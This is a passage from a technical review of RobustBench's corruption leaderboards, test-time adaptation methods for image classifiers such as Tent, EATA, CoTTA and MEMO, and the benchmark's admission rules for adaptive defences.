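Model B has the higher average accuracy, so RobustBench would rank it first. Model A has the lower mCE because its corruption errors are 10/40 on brightness and 70/90 on noise, while Model B's are 24/40 and 50/90. Each point of error adds 1.25 points to mCE on brightness but only 0.56 on noise.

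For real models, dividing the average error by AlexNet's usually gives a rough estimate of mCE. AlexNet's corruption accuracy on RobustBench is 21.12%, so its average error is 78.88%. The ordinary ResNet-50, a network from 2015, has an average error of 60.52%. Dividing this by AlexNet's error gives 76.7%, which matches the ResNet-50's published mCE. For two other ResNet-50s on the board, the same calculation comes within about a point of the published figure. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both average error and mCE, so its results need no conversion.

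Neither measure separates resistance to damage from general accuracy, because a classifier that makes fewer mistakes on clean images will tend to make fewer on damaged ones too. So Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculate a relative mCE, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing by AlexNet's figures. The ResNet-50 scores 105.0% on it, slightly worse than AlexNet. RobustBench's figures show the same pattern, with corruption lowering AlexNet's accuracy by 35.12 points and the ResNet-50's by 37.24. The ResNet-50 is therefore more accurate than AlexNet but, by this measure, no more robust.

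### ImageNet-3DCC

In May 2022, RobustBench added a second dataset, ImageNet-3DCC, to its ImageNet corruption leaderboard. It uses the corruptions that Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) presented in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*. They object that the corruptions in ImageNet-C don't account for depth. For example, its motion blur affects the whole picture equally, but when a real camera moves, distant objects blur less than near ones.

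Their fog shows how depth enters the calculation. For each pixel x,

I(x) = R(x) t(x) + A (1 − t(x)), with t(x) = exp(−β d(x)),

where R is the clean image, A is the light from the fog, d is the distance to the object and β sets the thickness of the fog. The factor t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. If 61% gets through at one distance, only 37% gets through at twice that distance. For defocus, the software divides the scene into layers by distance, keeps one region sharp and blurs the other layers according to how far they are from it. For motion blur, it turns the photograph into points in space and combines the views along a short camera path.

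ImageNet photographs have no distance measurements, so Kar and colleagues estimated them with a separate network, MiDaS. They checked these estimates on 1,280 corrupted images of scenes with known distances. A model's errors on images corrupted using estimated distances had a correlation of 0.79 with its errors on images corrupted using true distances. That model predicted the orientation of surfaces, so the check is only indirect evidence for classifiers.

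The full collection has 20 corruptions, and Croce and colleagues list 12 of them for ImageNet, each at five severities. The 12 are near focus, far focus, two kinds of motion blur, fog, flash, low light, sensor noise, reduced colour depth and three kinds of video damage. Low light, sensor noise and reduced colour depth use no distance information.

Croce and colleagues say they added ImageNet-3DCC because its corruptions are more realistic and because existing models may have overfitted to ImageNet-C. Kar and colleagues found similar overall trends on the two datasets, with some exceptions. ANT, which trains on noise chosen to be difficult for the network, has a better mCE on ImageNet-C than AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered copies of each image, but the two perform about equally on ImageNet-3DCC. Combining AugMix with DeepAugment, which distorts training images by passing them through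 a disrupted image-processing network, also helped much more on ImageNet-C than on ImageNet-3DCC. Overfitting could explain these differences, but the methods may also just happen to suit ImageNet-C's particular mix of corruptions.

ImageNet-3DCC has had little influence on the rankings. RobustBench still sorts its ImageNet entries by ImageNet-C, and the README's table has no column for the newer dataset.

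### A change in image preparation

Also in May 2022, the maintainers corrected how they prepared ImageNet-C images. The stored images are 224 pixels square, the size most of the networks expect. RobustBench had been enlarging them to 256 pixels and then cropping them to the central 224, which discarded about 23% of each picture and resampled the rest. After the maintainers removed this step, the top two entries swapped places. The maintainers did not name the two entries in their announcement.

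All seven models in the ImageNet-C table of an older README by Croce and colleagues have higher scores in the current version, by between 1.2 and 2.4 points. The ordinary ResNet-50 rose from 38.12% to 39.48%. A ResNet-50 trained only on repainted photographs rose from 37.95% to 39.92%, which moved it from just below the ordinary model to just above it. The fix probably explains most of these changes, though newer software versions can also shift scores slightly.

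Differences of a point or less between entries mean little, and comparisons between papers need even more caution. The ImageNet-C GitHub page lists an mCE of 76.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 80.6% for another group's ResNet-50.

### Standings

These are the leaders in the README by Croce and colleagues as of February 2026, with the ordinary models listed for comparison:

| Board | Leader | Leader, clean | Leader, corrupted | Ordinary model, clean | Ordinary model, corrupted |
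|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Compressed WideResNets, 2021 | 96.56% | 92.78% | 94.78% | 73.46% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Compressed WideResNets, 2021 | 79.93% | 71.08% | Not listed | Not listed |
| ImageNet-C | DeiT Base, 2022 | 81.38% | 67.55% | 76.72% | 39.48% |

On CIFAR-10-C, corruption lowers the leading model's accuracy by less than 4 points, compared with 21 for the ordinary model. The leading model uses batches of test images when it predicts, so it is not strictly static. The next entry, from the same paper, scores 90.94%.

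The leader on ImageNet-C is a transformer and the ordinary model is a ResNet-50, so the 28-point gap between them reflects differences in both architecture and training. The best ResNet-50 on the board, trained with a method called NoisyMix, scores 53.28%, about 14 points above the ordinary one. Better training therefore accounts for about half the gap, and the transformer and its own training account for the rest.

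None of the three boards has an entry from after 2022. *Domain Generalization on ImageNet-C*, an archived web ranking of published results, lists three static models well ahead of RobustBench's leader. The table uses AlexNet's average error to convert between the two measures, so the figures marked "about" are approximate.

| Model | Year | mCE | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT Base, RobustBench's leader | 2022 | About 41% | 67.55% |
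| MAE with DAT, ViT-H | 2022 | 31.4% | About 75% |
| CAFormer-B36 | 2022 | 30.8% | About 76% |
| DINOv2, ViT-g/14 | 2023 | 28.2% | About 78% |

By this estimate, the board is about 10 points behind a result from April 2023. The gap to the best models of 2026 is probably larger. But a later paper does not always contain newer results. The paper by Mao and colleagues appeared in March 2025, but its best ImageNet-C model is the same MAE network with 31.4%, and its discussion treats the 2023 conferences as the latest research.

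The missing models are mostly larger, and two of the three used extra training data. The RobustBench leader still compares well with networks of its own size. Mao and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16, a transformer about as large as DeiT Base, and reached 45.59% mCE, which is worse than the leader's estimated 41%.

The board also seems to lack the best version of DeepAugment, which combines it with AugMix. Its entry for *The Many Faces of Robustness*, the paper that introduced DeepAugment, scores 52.90%, equivalent to an mCE of about 60%, which matches the published figure for DeepAugment alone. The combination has an mCE of 53.6%, or a corruption accuracy of about 58%, which would make it the best ResNet-50 on the board.

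### Adversarial training and corrupted images

In the README's fog example, the adversarially trained models did far worse than the ordinary one. Averaged over all 15 types and five severities, though, the adversarially trained models on the CIFAR-10-C board do better:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, L2 training, extra data | 95.74% | 88.23% |
| WideResNet-70-16, L∞ training, extra data | 92.23% | 82.82% |
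| WideResNet-34-10, L∞ training, 2022 | 88.71% | 80.12% |
| WideResNet-34-10, L∞ training, 2021 | 85.32% | 76.78% |
| Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 73.46% |

The last adversarially trained model in the table is 9 points worse than the ordinary model on clean images and 3 points better on corrupted ones. The first two come from the same paper and have the same architecture, but the one trained against L2 changes did better on both clean and corrupted images. A model trained for the L∞ board is therefore not the best choice for common corruptions.

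Croce and colleagues refer to an explanation based on spatial frequency, the scale at which brightness varies across an image. Adversarial training makes a network ignore fine, pixel-level variation and rely on broader patterns. This helps with noise, which is mostly fine variation, and with blur, which removes fine detail. Fog, however, weakens contrast over large areas, which damages the patterns the network relies on.

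Adversarial training can also improve results when combined with other methods. On the CIFAR-10-C board, a small network, PreActResNet-18, scores 86.60% with AugMix and 88.53% with both AugMix and RLAT, a form of adversarial training. RLAT alone gives 84.10%, slightly less than the model trained with Gaussian noise.

A defence that fails against attackers may still help with ordinary changes to a picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested adversarial logit pairing, a defence that other researchers had already broken. They used short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame, and counted how often the model's label changed. On a smaller version of ImageNet, the defence reduced label changes by 41%.

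The evidence from full-size ImageNet is less favourable to adversarial training. The only adversarially trained model on that corruption board, a WideResNet-50-2 from 2020, scores 36.09%, below the ordinary ResNet-50's 39.48%. It loses fewer points to corruption, 32.55 against 37.24, but its clean accuracy is only 68.64%. In 2020, Rusak and colleagues likewise concluded that greater robustness to adversarial perturbations does not imply greater robustness to common corruptions. However, their ResNet-50 trained with noise, which did well on ImageNet-C, was also slightly more accurate under attack than an ordinary one.

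One model from 2020 is weak evidence about current adversarial training. The current leader of the ImageNet L∞ board has a clean accuracy of 78.62%, 10 points higher than the 2020 model. It could well beat the ordinary ResNet-50 on corrupted images, but the corruption board has no entry for it.

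## How models adapt at test time

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model, called the source model, to the images it receives. If a camera has been out of focus for an hour, the pictures from that hour carry information about the blur even without labels.

A model that adapts at test time may base its label for an image partly on the rest of the batch (the images it processes together) or on every image it has received so far, while a static model uses only the image itself.

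### Re-estimating batch normalisation statistics

Many classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a steady range. Each layer of the network produces a set of channels, and each channel records how strongly some feature appears at every position in the image. For each channel, batch normalisation computes

x̄ = (x − μ) / σ, then x′ = γ x̄ + β,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the channel's values, and γ and β are a scale and a shift learned in training. During training, μ and σ come from the current batch. A static model then uses fixed values that summarise the whole training set.

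Noise or fog changes the typical values in each channel, so the stored μ and σ no longer fit and the later layers receive numbers in a range they never saw in training. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, corrected this by mixing the stored statistics with those of the test batch:

μ = N/(N+n) · μ_train + n/(N+n) · μ_test

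σ² = N/(N+n) · σ²_train + n/(N+n) · σ²_test

Here n is the number of test images in the batch, and N sets the weight of the training statistics, as if they came from N images. With N = 16 and n = 32, the training statistics get a weight of 16/48 = 1/3 and the batch statistics get 32/48 = 2/3. If a channel had mean 0 and variance 1 in training, but has mean 0.6 and variance 2.5 on a batch of noisy images, the mixed mean is 0.4 and the mixed variance is 2. The layer then turns a value of 1.4 into (1.4 − 0.4)/√2, or about 0.71, while the static model leaves it at 1.4.

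Setting N = 0 ignores the training statistics, and a very large N effectively reproduces the static model. For batches of fewer than 32 images, Schneider and colleagues suggest an N between 8 and 128. Even one image can help, because each channel has a value at every position in the image. With N = 16, however, that image's statistics get a weight of only 1/17.

The method takes in a batch, replaces μ and σ, and returns labels for that batch, without using gradients or changing any learned weights. An image's label can therefore change if the other images in the batch change. Some later versions keep a running average of the statistics, so the label also depends on earlier batches.

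### Tent

Tent, short for test entropy, also adjusts γ and β. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, chose these because they make up less than 1% of a typical network's parameters, and changing all the weights without labels risked damaging what the network had learned. The loss is the entropy of the model's predicted probabilities,

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c,

which is large when the model is unsure and zero when one class has all the probability. For three classes, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give an entropy of 1.03, while 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.39. For each batch, Tent does the following:

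1. It runs the images through the network, using only the batch's own μ and σ in every normalisation layer.
2. It returns the labels.
3. It computes the average entropy of the predictions and its gradient with respect to γ and β.
4. It moves both a small step against the gradient: γ ← γ − η ∂H/∂γ, and likewise for β.

The new γ and β take effect with the next batch, unless the software runs the current batch again. The predicted label for an image therefore depends on the image, its batch and, through γ and β, all earlier batches.

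Lower entropy is a reasonable goal if confident predictions are usually right. On CIFAR-100-C, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues found that predictions with lower entropy were more often correct and that entropy rose with the severity of the corruption. But when a model trained on handwritten digits was tested on photographs of house numbers, Tent raised its error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

### EATA

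Tent learns from every image, including those the model can barely classify. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, adapted a ResNet-50 to noisy images using different subsets of them, and found that learning from the images with the highest entropy could reduce accuracy. Their method, EATA, updates the same parameters as Tent but gives each image a weight:

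S(x) = e^(E₀ − E(x)) if E(x) < E₀, and 0 otherwise.

E(x) is the entropy of the prediction and E₀ is a fixed threshold. An image just under the threshold gets a weight of about 1, and one whose entropy is one unit lower gets about 2.7.

A second filter removes images that would add little new information. EATA keeps a moving average of the model's past output probabilities and skips an image if the model's probabilities for that image have a high cosine similarity to the average. Skipping images also saves time, because computing gradients is the slow part of adapting.

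EATA also tries to prevent forgetting, the loss of accuracy on ordinary images after a model has adapted to damaged ones. It adds a penalty to the loss,

R = Σ_i ω_i (θ_i − θ_i°)²,

where θ_i is an adapted parameter, θ_i° its original value and ω_i an estimate of how much the model's predictions on ordinary images depend on it. This estimate, the Fisher information, comes from a small set of undamaged images with labels supplied by the model. The software needs to compute it only once, before adaptation begins, as *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) explains.

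EATA's need for undamaged images weakens the claim that it uses only the test stream. The test stream is the sequence of test images that the model receives, including their order and batch size. *RDumb* (2023) points out that EATA's official code takes the undamaged images from the ImageNet validation set, even though an adapting model should have no access to data like its training data.

### CoTTA

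CoTTA is a method for conditions that keep changing, such as a drive through sun, rain and a tunnel. Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, start with two copies of the source model, a student and a teacher. The teacher supplies the labels from which the student learns, and the student's weights slowly change the teacher. For each batch, the steps are:

1. The teacher predicts class probabilities y′. If the original source model is unsure about the images, the teacher instead averages its predictions over several randomly altered copies of each one (32 copies in the CIFAR experiments).
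2. The student predicts probabilities ŷ and takes a gradient step on the loss −Σ_c y′_c log ŷ_c, which can change all its weights.
3. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's: θ′ ← α θ′ + (1 − α) θ.
4. Each of the student's weights returns to its original value with probability p = 0.01.

The final label comes from the teacher. With α = 0.999, a common choice, each update moves the teacher's weights only 0.1% of the way toward the student's, so a single bad batch has little influence. After 1,000 updates, the starting weights still make up about 37% of the average.

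The random restoration in step 4 limits how far the student can drift. Each weight returns to its original value once every 100 steps on average, and about 63% of the weights do so at least once in any 100 steps. When Wang, Fink and colleagues left this step out, errors built up later in the sequence even with the averaged teacher.

CoTTA can still deteriorate over a very long stream. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) repeated the usual CIFAR-10-C sequence 100 times and found that accuracy eventually fell, even with α raised to 0.9999. CoTTA also needs memory for both networks and for the original weights.

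### MEMO

*MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) needs only one test image, whereas the methods described so far work best with many. It makes altered copies of the image, for example by rotating it slightly or changing its colours, and averages the model's probabilities over the copies. It then takes one gradient step on all the model's weights to reduce the entropy of that average, and the updated model labels the original image. MEMO resets the model to its source weights before each new image.

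Averaging the predictions before taking the entropy lets MEMO penalize disagreement between copies. Suppose the model predicts "cat" for one copy and "dog" for another, each with probability 1. Each prediction has zero entropy, so Tent's loss would already be at its minimum. The average gives each class a probability of 0.5 and has an entropy of 0.69, which MEMO reduces by pushing the model towards one answer for both copies.

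The label MEMO gives an image depends on that image and on the random choice of alterations, but not on any other test image. MEMO needs a gradient computation and many extra runs of the network for every image. It can also make the model consistently wrong, because the loss doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

### Test-time training

Test-time training gives the model a second task for which the correct answer is always available. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) rotate each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and have the network predict the angle. The network's early layers feed two branches, one for the object's class and one for the angle. Training minimises the sum of the two tasks' losses.

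When a test image arrives, the software makes randomly cropped and mirrored copies of it, rotates them and takes ten gradient steps on the rotation loss. These steps change the shared layers, which the class branch then uses to label the image. The standard version then discards the update. An online version takes one step per image and keeps the update, so later labels depend on all the earlier images.

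This works only if getting better at the second task also helps with the first. Sun and colleagues show for a simplified model that the gradients of the two losses need to point in similar directions. In their tests on video frames, updating the network raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6% but left accuracy on aeroplanes at 70.2%. They suggest that an aeroplane's angle is less informative because aeroplanes appear in many orientations. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) replaced the rotation task with reconstructing an image from some of its parts.

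Test-time training needs a model that was trained with the second branch, so it can't start from just any downloaded model. Tent, CoTTA and MEMO don't have this requirement.

### Input purification

Input purification changes the image rather than the classifier, usually to remove adversarial perturbations. A generative model that has learned what ordinary images look like produces a cleaned version, which the classifier then labels. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists purifiers built on several kinds of generative model, most recently diffusion models, which create images by removing noise step by step.

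A diffusion purifier adds random noise to the image over a chosen number of steps, which masks the attacker's small changes. The generator then removes the noise and fills in plausible detail. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that the number of steps is a compromise, because too much noise erases the object and too little leaves the attacker's changes in place.

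The label depends on one image and on the random noise added during purification, so two runs on the same image can give different labels. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced a well-known version, DiffPure, reports that purification is too slow for real-time use. It also reports that diffusion models are sensitive to colour, so the method doesn't help with corruptions that change an image's colours.

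### Episodic, online and continual adaptation

Adaptation is episodic if the software restores the source model after each image or batch. Online adaptation carries the model's changes forward through the stream. Continual adaptation is online adaptation to a stream whose corruption changes, without a reset or any signal that the corruption has changed.

The same method can run in more than one of these settings. Tent is normally online, but Zhang and colleagues also tested an episodic version. That version has to process each batch a second time after the update, because otherwise the reset would erase the update before any prediction used it.

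| Method, as usually run | What changes | What a label depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Re-estimated statistics | μ and σ | The image and its batch |
| Tent and EATA | μ, σ, γ and β | The image, its batch and all earlier batches |
| CoTTA | All weights | The image, its batch and all earlier batches |
| MEMO | All weights, for one image | The image and random alterations |
| Test-time training, standard | Shared layers, for one image | The image and random alterations |
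| Test-time training, online | Shared layers | The image and all earlier images |
| Diffusion purification | The image | The image and random noise |

Papers don't always use "online" and "episodic" in the same way. Wang, Fink and colleagues use "online" for a version of Tent that resets to the source model whenever the corruption type changes, and note that a deployed system would seldom know when to reset. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) appears to call the same kind of reset "episodic".

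The standard continual test runs through the 15 corruption types in a fixed order at severity 5. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) warns that methods can benefit from this predictable order. It describes harder streams in which one corruption fades gradually into the next, corruptions return after irregular intervals, or images of the same class arrive together. Many methods have results only for the standard order.

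### How adaptation fails

Small batches give poor estimates of μ and σ. If the images are independent, the typical error in an estimated mean shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so halving the error takes four times as many. Maharana and colleagues put the usual minimum for methods based on batch statistics at about 64 images. A home security camera that sends one picture at a time can't supply such a batch without delaying the model's predictions.

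A large batch doesn't help if the images are too alike. A car in a traffic jam may record hundreds of frames that show mostly other cars. The batch statistics then describe cars as well as the weather, and normalisation removes some of the signal that identifies the cars. Hwang and colleagues measured a related effect with a ResNet-50 that received ImageNet-C images one at a time. EATA's accuracy was 38.22% when the images came in random order and 30.78% when they came class by class.

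Learning from the model's own predictions is also risky, because a confident mistake looks the same as a confident correct answer. Suppose the model labels a foggy picture of a dog "ship". Reducing the entropy makes "ship" more likely for this picture, and because all images share γ and β, it can make "ship" more likely for other foggy pictures too. The predictions for those pictures then have lower entropy, so the pictures may pass a filter like EATA's and make the model favor "ship" even more.

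Eventually the model may give every image the same label, a failure known as collapse. Tent's loss does not rule this out, since a model that is certain every image shows a ship has zero entropy. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) found that the gradients grow sharply as a model starts to collapse and then shrink almost to zero. Further updates then barely change the model, so it can't recover without a reset.

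Errors can also build up. In the continual test on CIFAR-100-C by Wang, Fink and colleagues, Tent mislabelled 37.2% of images under the first corruption type and 90.4% under the last. Re-estimating the statistics for each batch, which carries nothing forward, mislabelled 41.2% under the last type. That type was therefore not unusually hard, and most of Tent's error on it came from its earlier updates.

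Frequent resets limit the damage but also discard useful learning. RDumb resets the model at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The interval and the learning rate are hard to choose in practice because there are no labels to check whether the model has improved.

### Models without batch normalisation

Transformers, which now lead the ImageNet boards, mostly use layer normalisation. It computes the mean and variance from the features of a single image, so there are no stored statistics to replace. Maharana and colleagues conclude that methods centred on batch normalisation fail on transformers. Their conclusion is right for methods that re-estimate statistics but too strong for entropy minimisation, which can adjust layer normalisation's learned scale and shift.

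Independence from the batch can even be an advantage. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) found that models with layer or group normalisation (which also works on one image at a time) adapted more steadily with small batches, mixed corruptions or uneven classes. They could still collapse, so the paper introduced SAR, which ignores high-entropy images and minimises

max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ r of H(x; θ + Δ).

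SAR finds the small change Δ to the adapted parameters θ that raises the entropy most, then updates θ to reduce the entropy at θ + Δ. This favours values of θ where a slightly wrong update does little harm.

SAR and its successors are still unreliable when images arrive one at a time. Hwang and colleagues ran recent methods 100 times each on ImageNet-C fog with a batch size of one, and some collapsed in up to two thirds of the runs, while their own method, OriTTA, never collapsed. Before testing, OriTTA uses the source model's final layer to calculate where the features of each class should lie. It then learns only from images whose features fall near the location calculated for their predicted class.

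OriTTA also tests directly for collapse by storing one image for each class and regularly relabeling them all with the current model. With ten classes, the most common label covers about 10% of the stored images if the model is healthy and 100% if it has fully collapsed. The software restores the source model if the labels become too concentrated. The 100 fog runs are encouraging, but they come from the method's designers.

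Other recent methods avoid computing gradients directly, which saves memory on small devices. FOA (2024) keeps a transformer's weights fixed and adds a few adjustable vectors, called prompts, to its input. It tries many versions of the prompts and repeatedly adjusts them towards those that work best. FOZO (2026) also adjusts prompts, but estimates the gradient by comparing the loss at slightly different settings. LAME, an older method, keeps the whole model fixed and corrects only its output scores.

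### Vision-language models

CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, learned from pictures paired with text. It classifies an image by turning it into a vector v and comparing v with a vector t_y for a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog". The probability of class y is

p(y) = exp(cos(v, t_y)/τ) / Σ_k exp(cos(v, t_k)/τ),

where τ is a constant learned in training. An adaptation method can change the image vector, the class vectors or the final probabilities.

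*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 20 methods and groups them by what they update. TPT, a common baseline, updates parameters. It works much like MEMO, but adjusts only learnable vectors that stand in for the wording of the class descriptions, and uses only the altered copies of an image on which CLIP is most confident. TDA keeps a memory of confidently labelled test images and compares each new image with them, so its labels depend on the images that came before. ZERO updates nothing and labels each image by a vote among CLIP's predictions for the copies on which it is most confident.

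The gradient step seems to matter less than the extra copies. On four ImageNet-style test sets with natural changes, such as sketches and unusual photographs, unadapted CLIP averaged 57.20%, TPT 59.91% and ZERO 60.93%. In another experiment, increasing TPT's gradient steps from 1 to 20 raised accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1% but took about 15 times as long.

Carrying parameter changes forward can again cause collapse. Huang and colleagues found that updating CLIP's parameters online led to collapse without safeguards such as periodic resets. Freezing the parameters does not fully protect a model either. BCA keeps them frozen and instead updates its estimates of each class's typical features and frequency from the test stream. It slightly improved CLIP's average on the natural test sets but cut its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 25.51% to 3.93%. No method was best on every kind of change. TPS, which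 shifts the class vectors, had the highest average on the natural test sets, while BATCLIP, which adapts CLIP's normalisation layers, had the highest on corrupted images.

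## The admission rules and why they exclude adaptation

RobustBench accepts a classifier only if it meets three conditions:

- The model must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to the image.
- The forward pass, the computation that turns an image into class scores, must be fully deterministic.
- The forward pass must not contain an optimisation loop.

Croce and colleagues introduced these restrictions to keep out defences that make standard attacks fail without making a model harder to fool. Most test-time adaptation methods break at least one of the restrictions.

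### The reason for each rule

The gradient rule excludes models that, for example, round pixel values before classifying an image. Suppose a model rounds each value to the nearest multiple of 17, which leaves 16 levels between 0 and 255. It rounds 5 down to 0, and a tiny change to the 5 doesn't alter the result, so the gradient is zero. But if an attacker raises the 5 by eight, the most the L∞ limit allows, the model rounds the resulting 13 up to 17. The rounding more than doubles the attacker's change, but the zero gradient gives a gradient-based attack no information about this.

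Attacks that use no gradients still work on such a model, but they are weaker. BPDA, the technique that lowered the MeanSparse scores, can also help, but the attacker has to choose a suitable substitute for each defence, and Croce and colleagues consider such evaluations hard to standardise. They also knew of no competitive defence that relied only on zero gradients, so the rule had little effect on the leaderboard. The words "in general" allow some zero gradients, and RobustBench lists MeanSparse, which blocks the gradient only for features close to their average.

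The determinism rule exists because a randomised model may give the same image different labels on different runs, so robust accuracy would need a new definition. If a model labels an altered image correctly in 90% of runs, it will probably pass a single test, but it has only a 12% chance of being right 20 times in a row. Randomness also makes gradients noisy, which weakens standard attacks. The usual remedy is Expectation over Transformation (EoT), which averages gradients over many runs. Croce and colleagues describe EoT as often effective but not always sufficient.

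They acknowledge that randomness can improve robustness and even help prove it. The README for RobustBench's website likewise says that defences usually only hinder attacks, but that those with provable guarantees are an exception. Its example is a 2019 method that classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. It doesn't make clear whether such a method may enter the leaderboard.

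Croce and colleagues object that optimisation loops make backpropagation very difficult or extremely compute-intensive. Backpropagation is the standard way to compute gradients, by working backwards through a model's calculations. Without it, researchers usually have to attack each defence with its own combination of hand-crafted losses.

### What a loop does to an attacker

Consider a defence that adjusts an image before classifying it. It starts from x_0 = x and takes K steps,

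x_(k+1) = x_k − η ∇A(x_k),

where A is a loss that needs no label, such as the disagreement between the model's predictions for two altered copies of the image. The classifier then labels x_K. An attacker with a loss L needs its gradient with respect to the original image, which by the chain rule is

∇_x L = (I − ηH_0)(I − ηH_1) … (I − ηH_(K−1)) ∇L(x_K).

Here, I is the identity matrix, and H_k is the matrix of second derivatives of A at x_k. Each bracket describes how one step of the defence passes on a small change to the image.

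To work backwards through the loop, the software has to keep the intermediate values from every step, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps, K. If one step needs 2 gigabytes, 40 steps need 80. The attacker can keep only some of the values and recompute the rest, but this takes more time.

Adaptive defences are slow to evaluate because every prediction runs the whole adaptation loop. Against a 40-step defence, AutoAttack's 1,900 iterations and 5,000 queries require 276,000 defence steps for each image that withstands the attack, not counting the computation needed to differentiate through them. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) studied nine defences that adapt during prediction and found that they took between 2 and 518 times as long as their underlying static models.

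Even with unlimited memory and time, the gradient may be useless. For an image with a single pixel value, each bracket in the formula is a number. If that number is 0.5, 10 steps multiply the gradient by about 0.001, and 40 steps multiply it by about 10^(−12). If it is −1.5, 40 steps make the gradient about 11 million times larger.

A vanishing gradient does not show that the model is safe. Suppose the loop moves every positive starting value to 1 and every negative one to −1. If the value starts at 0.02, a tiny change has almost no effect on the result, so the gradient is close to zero. But lowering the starting value by 0.03 changes the result to −1, which may change the label.

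Some loops also clip the image after each step, which makes them hard to differentiate. The attacker can then use BPDA, which computes the gradient as if the loop returned the image unchanged. Croce, Gowal and colleagues point out that this approximation can be weaker when the loop has many iterations. If each step shrinks one kind of change by 5% and another by half, 40 steps preserve 13% of the first and practically none of the second. BPDA computes the gradient as if both survived intact, so the attack may use much of its allowed perturbation on changes that the defence removes.

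The same difficulty arises when a method changes the model rather than the image. MEMO's new weights depend on the test image, so the attacker has to account for each pixel's effect on the weights as well as its direct effect on the label.

Short loops are much easier to attack than long ones. Croce, Gowal and colleagues could differentiate directly through a defence that takes one step. The rule still excludes both one-step and 40-step loops.

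### Reliable scores and the promise to lift the rules

Croce and colleagues knew that the restrictions would exclude some defences that might work. They prioritised reliable scores over accepting every kind of defence, because a leaderboard without the restrictions might drastically overestimate some entries. They admit that the exclusions could bias the leaderboard, and they promise to lift the restrictions if reliable standard tests for the excluded models become available.

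The restrictions make sense for a leaderboard run by a few maintainers, who would otherwise have to design a new attack for almost every unusual entry. But Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, who helped introduce the restrictions, later wrote with colleagues in a 2022 study of adaptive defences that the rules may unnecessarily limit the development of robust models.

That study was the most direct attempt to meet the condition for lifting the rules, but it failed. The most effective evaluations of the nine defences used eight different combinations of techniques. Some attacked the full defence with gradients, some transferred altered images from the static model, and one used RayS. Croce, Gowal and colleagues published recommendations for testing such defences, but said they could not provide a standard procedure.

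The README by Croce and colleagues still contained all three rules in August 2025, almost five years after the benchmark's first preprint.

The promise may be hard to keep. According to RobustBench's website, adaptive evaluations cannot be standardised by definition, because researchers design each one for a particular defence. If defences with loops always need such evaluations, no standard test will be good enough for them. The rules could then change only if someone found a general attack that worked on many of these defences, or if the maintainers accepted results from attacks that differ between entries. The maintainers already accept such results for models that meet the rules, through the column for external evaluations.

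### Models that read a whole batch

The definition of a classifier adds a restriction beyond the three rules. Croce and colleagues define a classifier as a function f: R^d → R^C, which takes the d numbers in one image and returns C class scores. A model that takes a batch of n images is a different kind of function, with n × d inputs and n × C outputs.

This definition excludes methods that the three rules would allow. Re-estimating batch normalisation statistics, for example, involves no randomness or optimisation, and the gradients are not zero. But the label predicted for an image can depend on the other images in the batch, so f(x) has no single value.

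The table compares the methods from the previous section with the conditions. It counts a single gradient step during prediction as an optimisation loop.

| Method | Deterministic | No optimisation loop | Label depends on one image only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-estimated statistics, from a batch | Yes | Yes | No |
| Re-estimated statistics, from one image | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tent and EATA | Yes | No | No |
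| CoTTA | No | No | No |
| MEMO | No | No | Yes |
| Test-time training, standard | No | No | Yes |
| Diffusion purification | No | Unclear | Yes |

Diffusion purification repeats a denoising step many times but does not necessarily minimise a loss. Its random noise breaks the determinism rule in any case.

Read literally, the rules allow a model that re-estimates its statistics from one image at a time. The ImageNet transformers already on the leaderboard do something similar, since their layer normalisation also computes its statistics from each test image.

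When a model is tested under attack, there are practical reasons to require that each prediction depend on only one image. AutoAttack drops each image once an attack succeeds on it, which could change a batch-dependent model's predictions for the remaining images. The README's sample command for testing a model sets the batch size to 128. This affects only speed and memory use for a static model, but it can also affect the score of a batch-dependent model.

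Methods that retain updates from earlier images cause a further problem. Each query that an attack sends to Tent would update the model, so by the 5,000th query its parameters would differ from those at the start. The model might then correctly classify an altered image that it had misclassified earlier.

### The corruption boards have no attacker

The reasons for the three rules all concern attacks. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that nobody is trying to change the classifier's decision on the corruption boards, but their paper sets out the rules for the whole leaderboard and gives no separate reason for applying them to corruptions.

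None of the three reasons applies to the CIFAR-10-C test. The test never computes a gradient, so it doesn't matter whether the gradient is zero, noisy or slow to compute. An optimisation loop makes the test slower but no less accurate. Randomness adds a little uncertainty, but it is negligible over 750,000 damaged images. For a model with 90% accuracy that draws fresh randomness for each image, it adds a standard error of at most 0.035 percentage points.

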